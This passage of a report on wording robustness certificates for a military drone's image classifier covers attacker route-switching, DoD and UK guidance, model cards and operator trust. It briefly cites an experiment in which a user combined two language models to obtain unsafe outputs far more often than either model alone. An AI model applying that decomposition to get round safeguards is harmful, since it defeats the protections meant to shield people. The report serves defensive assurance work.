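where a and a′ are the success rates on the certified route before and after certified training, and b is the best rate on any other route.

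With a = 0.8 and a′ = 0.3, the gain is zero if camouflage already works 90% of the time, because the enemy would have used it anyway. If the best alternative works 60% of the time, the enemy switches to it and the gain is 0.2. The gain is the full 0.5 only if no alternative works more than 30% of the time.

The effect of cancelling tests also changes. This table shows the enemy's best success rate when trials would reduce the best alternative by 0.1.

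| Best alternative | Neither certificate nor trials | Certificate only | Trials only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, or 0.8 after trials | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6, or 0.5 after trials | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the certificate adds nothing, and it is harmful if there is any chance that it will displace the trials. In the second row, the trials achieve nothing until the certificate has closed the enemy's best route, and the certificate is worth having even if it displaces the trials. Critics who dismiss certificates because enemies will go around them overlook the second case. An army that has already dealt with the easier attacks may have good reason to want a certificate.

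The first row still seems closer to the drone's situation, because camouflage is so much easier than tampering with an image feed. Suppose the enemy accounts for difficulty by subtracting 0.4 from the success rate of tampering and 0.1 from that of camouflage. An attack on the feed that works 80% of the time is then worth 0.4, and camouflage that works 60% of the time is worth 0.5. The enemy chooses camouflage from the start, so the certificate adds no protection, even though the feed attack succeeds more often.

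A real enemy won't know all these rates and may waste some attempts on the certified route. The value of the certificate would then lie between the fixed-share result and the best-route result. To estimate it, the program office needs to know how well the other attacks work. It can learn that only from trials, which it might be tempted to cancel once it has a certificate.

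## How should a certificate be worded for program offices and operators?

A sound certificate states the limits of the proof along with the result. "Certified robust to adversarial attack" leaves out which model the supplier certified, on which images, against how large a change to those images, and what an enemy could still do. American and British military guidance calls for evidence that AI systems can withstand an adversary, but leaves much of the wording to suppliers, testers and program offices.

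### What military guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems. Testers need methods to evaluate measures such as accuracy and "robustness against adversarial inputs", and live-fire tests must include data poisoning and evasion. The manual defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system and sets no limit on the size of the change, so the term covers camouflage nets as well as altered pixels. Its procedures don't mention mathematical proofs of robustness or require testers to state what they assume an attacker can do.

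The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a guide for government test teams, says that formal methods, where they apply, give more confidence in their conclusions than tests can. It describes ways to analyse how small changes affect a neural network, and mentions a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. But it says that applying formal methods to machine learning "remains largely a research area". In the section on formal methods, the department asks for a clear statement of the property to prove, but not for a list of the attacks that the property leaves out.

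The department also notes that some specialists use "robustness" to mean insensitivity to small changes, while others use it to mean acceptable worst-case performance. In its advice on official certifications, it calls sensitivity to small changes "brittleness" and uses "robustness" only for worst-case performance. In those terms, the drone's certificate is limited evidence about brittleness, but a program manager who reads "certified robust" could reasonably take it as a promise that the drone will perform acceptably in the worst conditions it meets.

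The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats formal verification as one source of evidence for an assurance case, alongside tests, and advises developers to record defeaters. It lists greater "user trust and acceptance" as a benefit of formal guarantees, and cost, difficulty with large systems and a poor fit with complex physical surroundings as drawbacks. It does not list the danger that users will trust more than the developers proved. In its advice on adversarial testing, the department warns that assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats, and a robustness certificate needs the same warning.

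Britain's main directive is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. The boards of the main defence organisations must make a yearly statement of ethical assurance about their AI, supported by "appropriate, auditable evidence". Software requirements must describe the operating context, including the distribution of the training and test data. For the drone, "61% certified" would therefore need a description of the terrain, season and light in the test pictures. The ministry also wants training to help users understand a system's limits and adjust their trust to the conditions. It calls the directive partly an "aiming point" because many supporting tools are still in development.

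NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and planned a first version by the end of that year. In November 2024, the ministry still described it as in development, so a supplier should check its current status before citing it. A certificate under such a standard would be an official certification, so a supplier that also held a robustness certificate would need to give the two clearly different names.

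The rules also keep changing. In *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, Jamison (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had issued a new manual for cyber testing of all its systems during development. A certificate statement should therefore name the edition of any rule it claims to satisfy.

### Narrow claims with an expiry date

Richard and colleagues studied language-model agents in command and control, a harder case than the drone's classifier. They reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight assumptions that testers commonly make, including that a system will behave the same way when they repeat a test, that earlier evidence stays current, and that tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave. Agents weaken all eight assumptions, so a program can complete every required test and still have no sound argument that the results apply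 in the field.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how an agent system will behave. They think developers could support narrower claims if the test methods mature:

- Commanders rely on the agent only for a stated role in a stated context.
- Evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when the agent's final answer looks acceptable.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before the agent carries them out.
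- Testers have measured how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

Where nobody can produce evidence, Richard and colleagues want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty and conditions under which the approval or its evidence expires. Military authorities could reopen an approval when monitoring detects a change in behaviour, or agree beforehand which updates leave the evidence valid. Richard and colleagues do not know how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

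They inferred these problems from how agents and test methods work, not from failures in operational tests. Their sources are public and mostly American, British or from NATO, so classified programmes may have better methods. Their analysis excludes ordinary classifiers, and the drone's model does not accumulate memories as an agent can. But the evidence for the drone's model can still go out of date when the army moves to new terrain or the enemy changes tactics, so a narrow claim with an expiry date and an owner suits it too.

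### What the statement should contain

A formal proof needs a stated property, something to assess and a method. To be useful, a certificate must also state how far the result extends beyond the test pictures and what it leaves out. This table uses the drone example, with some invented details.

| Item | Entry for the drone | Possible mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.2, with the fingerprint of the exact file, the number format and the processor | A compressed or retrained model has the same certificates |
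| Pictures | 1,000 independent daylight pictures of desert, and who chose them | The result applies to woodland or snow |
| Property | The label is correct, and no change within the limit can alter it | The certifier can tell whether a label is correct during use |
| Norm and radius | ℓ2 radius of 0.5 with pixel values from 0 to 1, or about a third of a grey level if spread over the whole picture | The proof covers every change too small to see |
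| Share certified | 610 of 1,000 | All pictures have this protection |
| Accuracy without an attack | 900 of 1,000; an ordinary model gets 950 | The certificate had no cost |
| Statistical confidence | At least 57% for pictures of this kind, with 95% confidence | Accuracy in the field will be at least 61% |
| Certifier | Name and version of the software, and who ran it | An independent authority approved the model |
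| Not covered | Larger changes, replaced or missing pictures, nets, paint, decoys, corrupted training data | No attack will work |
| Expiry | The changes after which someone must repeat the proof or the measurement | The result lasts as long as the drone |
| Owner | The official responsible for each remaining gap | Someone else is dealing with it |

The entry on the model should also say that the certificate covers only one component. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which a malicious user combined two language models and got unsafe results 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment did not involve image classifiers, but it shows why it is safer for the certificate to refer to "the model's labels" than to "the drone".

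The expiry entry should separate changes that invalidate the proof, such as retraining, from changes that only make the measured share irrelevant, such as a move to snowy terrain.

Compression is easy to overlook because the supplier may consider it routine. The Department of Defense tells testers to consider the effects of compression when a program moves a model between platforms. In its AI guidebook, the department also warns that most formal methods assume exact arithmetic, while many models use low-precision numbers.

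For a Lipschitz network, engineers can calculate how much this matters. Suppose compression changes each score by at most e for every possible picture. The winning score could fall by e and the runner-up could rise by e, so the original lead m could shrink by 2e. The radius that engineers can still prove is

(m − 2e)/(√2 × L).

With L = 1 and m = 0.8, the original radius is about 0.57, which is enough for a certificate at 0.5. If e is 0.1, the provable radius falls to about 0.42 and the picture no longer qualifies for that certificate. The supplier could avoid the problem by certifying the compressed model directly, with a method that allows for rounding.

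The certificate should state the model's accuracy when it is not under attack, because contracts affect what developers build. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical detector whose contract rewards only a high chance of detecting a chemical attack. The developer might then build a detector with too many false alarms to be usable. A contract that rewards only certified accuracy could have a similar effect. Suppose one model labels 90% of unattacked pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 61%, while another has scores of 80% and 65%. The contract would favour the second model, although it makes twice as many mistakes on unattacked pictures.

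The source of the pictures matters for the same reason. The Department of Defense requires a separate test set that developers never see, with some conditions that differ from the training data. It also wants contracts to give testers access to the model's trained values. With both, a government team could run the certifier itself and replace the supplier's figure with its own. The full statement would fit naturally in the model card, a short document on a model's uses and limits that the manual already requires.

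### Examples from other standards

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It treats stability as a property over a stated set of inputs, which is a good basis for describing the images, the norm and the radius. But a supplier can precisely describe a set of inputs that no enemy would stay within.

Common Criteria evaluations deal with attackers more directly. The supplier writes a security target, which identifies the product, lists the threats and the assumptions about its surroundings, and describes the security functions that evaluators will check. For the drone's model, the supplier would have to state whether an enemy can reach the image feed and whether it can disguise vehicles. As with Windows 2000, though, buyers may never open the security target to see how it limits the headline claim.

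The seL4 project explains on a public web page what its proofs assume, including that the hardware works correctly and that the code that starts the system is correct. Engineers can turn each assumption into a check. The drone's statement could list its assumptions in the same way. Engineers could then check that the drone carries the model that the evaluator examined by comparing two files, and intelligence staff and the red team could assess whether attackers change the picture by at most 0.5.

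### One result for three readers

The Department of Defense notes that what goes into an assurance package depends on whose trust a program needs and how much confidence the risks require. An assessor, a program office and an operator make different decisions, so each needs a different wording of the claim "certified robust to adversarial attack".

For the assessor, it could read:

> Without an attack, model 3.2 correctly labels 900 of 1,000 independent daylight pictures of desert. For 610 of the 1,000, the label is correct and provably cannot be altered by any change of up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm (pixel values from 0 to 1). With 95% confidence, the share of pictures of this kind with that guarantee is at least 57%. The supplier ran the certifier, and the government test team repeated the run on the drone's processor. The proof does not cover larger changes, replaced or missing pictures, disguised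 vehicles or corrupted training data. Any change to the model, number format or image processing requires repeating the proof, and a new camera, season or terrain requires measuring the share again.

The program office decides which tests to fund and whether to recommend fielding:

> The supplier has proved that, for 61% of the desert test pictures, very small changes to the digital picture cannot cause a wrong label. This does not show that the drone can recognise vehicles under nets or paint, or detect a replaced video feed, so it does not justify cancelling or reducing tests of those attacks. The office still needs camouflage trials and a test of feed authentication before fielding. The annex lists who is responsible for each and when it is due. The supplier must repeat the proof after every model update.

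The operator decides whether to act on a label:

> Labels can be wrong even when the system appears certain. Nobody has yet shown that it can recognise vehicles under nets or paint, or in woodland or snow. Look at the picture before you act on a label. Report any label that does not match what you see.

The operator's version states when to be careful and what to do. It omits the certificate because an operator cannot tell whether an enemy's change is within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. If the camouflage trials go well, the program office can replace the second sentence with the results.

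None of the three versions uses "robust" or "certified". The program office's version uses "proved", which is accurate but may make readers feel more confident that they understand the system, as in the robo-adviser experiment.

### The certificate's place in the assurance case

The earlier claim that "deliberate interference rarely changes a label" is too strong. Even attacks within the certified radius could cause a wrong label on up to 39% of the test pictures. The drone's assurance case therefore needs a narrower sub-claim, listed with its assumptions and the remaining doubts.

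| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Open defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| If an attacker changes desert pictures by at most 0.5, at least 57% still get a correct label | Certificates and the government's repeat run | The pictures represent the mission; the right model is on the drone | All the pictures come from one season |
| The receiver rejects altered, replaced or repeated pictures | Authentication tests | The secret key stays secret | An attacker inside the relay could alter pictures before it issues a new code |
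| The model recognises vehicles that an enemy has disguised | None yet | – | Nets, paint and decoys |
| Nobody has tampered with the training pictures | Records of where each picture came from | The records are complete | Someone could have altered a scene before the developers photographed it |

The limit of 0.5 is part of the first sub-claim, so an assessor can accept that claim without believing that the enemy will stay within the limit. The other rows have to cover an enemy who exceeds it. Until there is evidence for the third row, the case cannot support a general claim about interference, even if the certified accuracy rises to 90%.

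The program office could wait for the camouflage trials or claim less. For example, it might let operators use the labels only to decide which pictures to examine first. Even then, if the model labels a disguised tank "civilian car", operators may leave the picture until last and not see it in time. The office would need to test this use with operators before relying on it.

Each open defeater also needs an owner who can pay for the missing test or restrict the drone's use. When one organisation transfers an AI system to another, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires the receiving organisation's responsible AI officer to understand and accept the risk. If the handover document lists the open defeaters, the new officer has to accept each one individually, so each still has an owner after the transfer.

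### Should operators see certificates?

A "certified" mark on every stable label would be true but easy to misread. In the earlier example, 650 of 1,000 labels passed the certifier, and 40 of those were wrong. It might be safer to leave the labels that passed unmarked and ask the operator to check the rest.

Suppose the drone sends 200 ordinary pictures an hour, in the same proportions. The system would ask the operator to check 70 of them, 12 of which have wrong labels. At ten seconds each, the checks take about 12 minutes. If the operator spots every mistake among them, the checks catch 12 of the hour's 20 wrong labels, compared with about seven for 70 pictures chosen at random. The request is therefore useful in ordinary conditions, even though 58 of the 70 labels are right and the operator may grow tired of checking them.

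It helps less with a disguised tank that the model confidently labels "truck", because that picture may pass. Operators may also start to assume that a label is safe when there is no request. They should therefore also check some of the other pictures, particularly when they have reason to suspect camouflage.

For many Lipschitz networks, the check only tests whether the winning score leads the runner-up by a minimum amount. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, a certificate at radius 0.5 means that the lead is at least 0.71. There is no good reason for an operator's display to label this result "certified" if it would label a similar score from another model "high confidence".

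The system could also use the result without showing it to anyone. The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor decides whether to use a machine-learning model's output or switch to a simpler, more dependable system. The monitor might check whether a very small change to the input would alter the output, which a certifier can determine by proof. Testers would still have to show that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable. A certifier alone cannot detect this if 40 of 100 wrong labels pass its check. If the fallback is a person, testers also have to consider attention, fatigue and response time.

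More explanation on the screen may not solve the problem. Richard and colleagues say explanations are often insufficient and can sometimes increase over-reliance. They warn that operators pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable in routine use, and that approval can become automatic. They recommend recording how often operators reject a system's recommendations, and why. For the drone, a fall in rejections could mean the model has improved or operators have stopped checking. To tell which, testers would occasionally need to insert pictures they know are mislabelled.

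### Who should have access to the details?

Because certificates can help attackers, Cullen and colleagues would restrict them to trusted people. Richard and colleagues have a similar concern about agents, and advise developers to keep a monitoring system's thresholds secret from adversaries. But secrecy also makes it harder for anyone outside the supplier to notice a mistake.

The risk of disclosing results depends on how detailed they are. An attacker can use the radius for a particular picture, or repeated access to the certifier, to guide a search. The overall figure of 61% is much less useful for that. Evaluators and the red team need the individual results and the certifier to check the supplier's work. The overall results, the limits and the open defeaters are enough for the program office and the fielding authority. A drone that might be captured should not display or store radii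 unless it needs them to operate.

The list of open defeaters is also sensitive, because an enemy could use it to find weaknesses, but keeping all of it from operators would be a mistake. An enemy already knows that camouflage might work, and operators who don't know that nobody has tested the drone against camouflage nets may trust it when they shouldn't. A program office can put a newly discovered weakness in a classified annex and still give operators a plain instruction, such as to confirm every vehicle in woodland by eye.

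Allies need enough detail to make their own decision. Before British forces use AI from another country, the Ministry of Defence requires their responsible AI officer to be satisfied that it meets British policy. A foreign supplier's claim of "61% certified" would not help that officer much without the source of the pictures and a list of the attacks not covered.

### Will anyone read the limits?

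A long list of caveats can protect its author without informing anyone. The Nimrod project team did not read its safety reports carefully, and there is no reason to expect a busy program office to study a two-page annex on norms. The assessor still needs the full list, but the versions for program offices and operators should contain only limits that could change their decisions.

People copy single sentences into slides, so the sentence with the percentage should also mention "very small changes" and "desert test pictures". The next sentence should name the most likely attack that the proof does not cover. A writer can test a summary by checking whether a stranger would misunderstand its most favourable sentence when reading it alone.

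Some limits can also be enforced even if nobody reads the certificate. The drone's software can refuse to load a model file that differs from the certified one. The approval form can require the results of the camouflage trials before an official can sign. The Department of Defense advises programs in its autonomy guidebook to document the acceptable risk and range of behaviour before deployment, which makes it harder to lower the standard when the trials go badly.

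Before adopting any wording, the program office should test whether people understand it. The Department of Defense already requires testers to evaluate the instructions users receive and how well users can predict a system's behaviour when it operates outside its expected limits. The program office could similarly ask readers of a certificate statement to predict how the system will behave outside those limits.

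| Question | Correct answer | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the result show that the drone can recognise a tank under a net? | No | The proof covers any attack |
| A label passes the stability check. Can it be wrong? | Yes | "Certified" means correct |
| The supplier compresses the model. Does the result still apply? | Not until someone repeats the proof | The result belongs to the product name |
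| The drone moves to woodland. Will 61% of pictures still have this protection? | Nobody knows | The result applies everywhere |
| Someone invents a new attack within the limit. Can it change one of the 610 certified labels? | No, if the certifier and the installed model are correct | The proof is worthless |

The last question checks for too little trust. Without it, a statement could get a perfect score by persuading readers that certificates mean nothing.

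Testers should recruit readers from the program offices and units that will receive the certificate, then randomly give each reader either the old phrase or the new statement. If 40% of those who read the old phrase think the certificate covers camouflage, and the new wording cuts this to 20%, a study with about 82 readers in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that a mistake is rare requires calculating an upper limit on its true rate. If none of 30 readers makes the mistake, that limit is 9.5% at 95% confidence. If none of 59 does, it falls to just under 5%.

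People can answer written questions correctly and still make poor decisions, so program staff should also divide a fixed budget among possible tests. Operators should work through a simulated mission that includes disguised vehicles and wrong labels given with high confidence. Testers would count how often operators accept wrong labels and reject correct ones, then repeat the exercise some months later, when people may remember the percentage but not its limits. If program staff still cut the camouflage trials after reading the revised statement, the supplier should leave the percentage out of the summary and keep it in the assessor's version.
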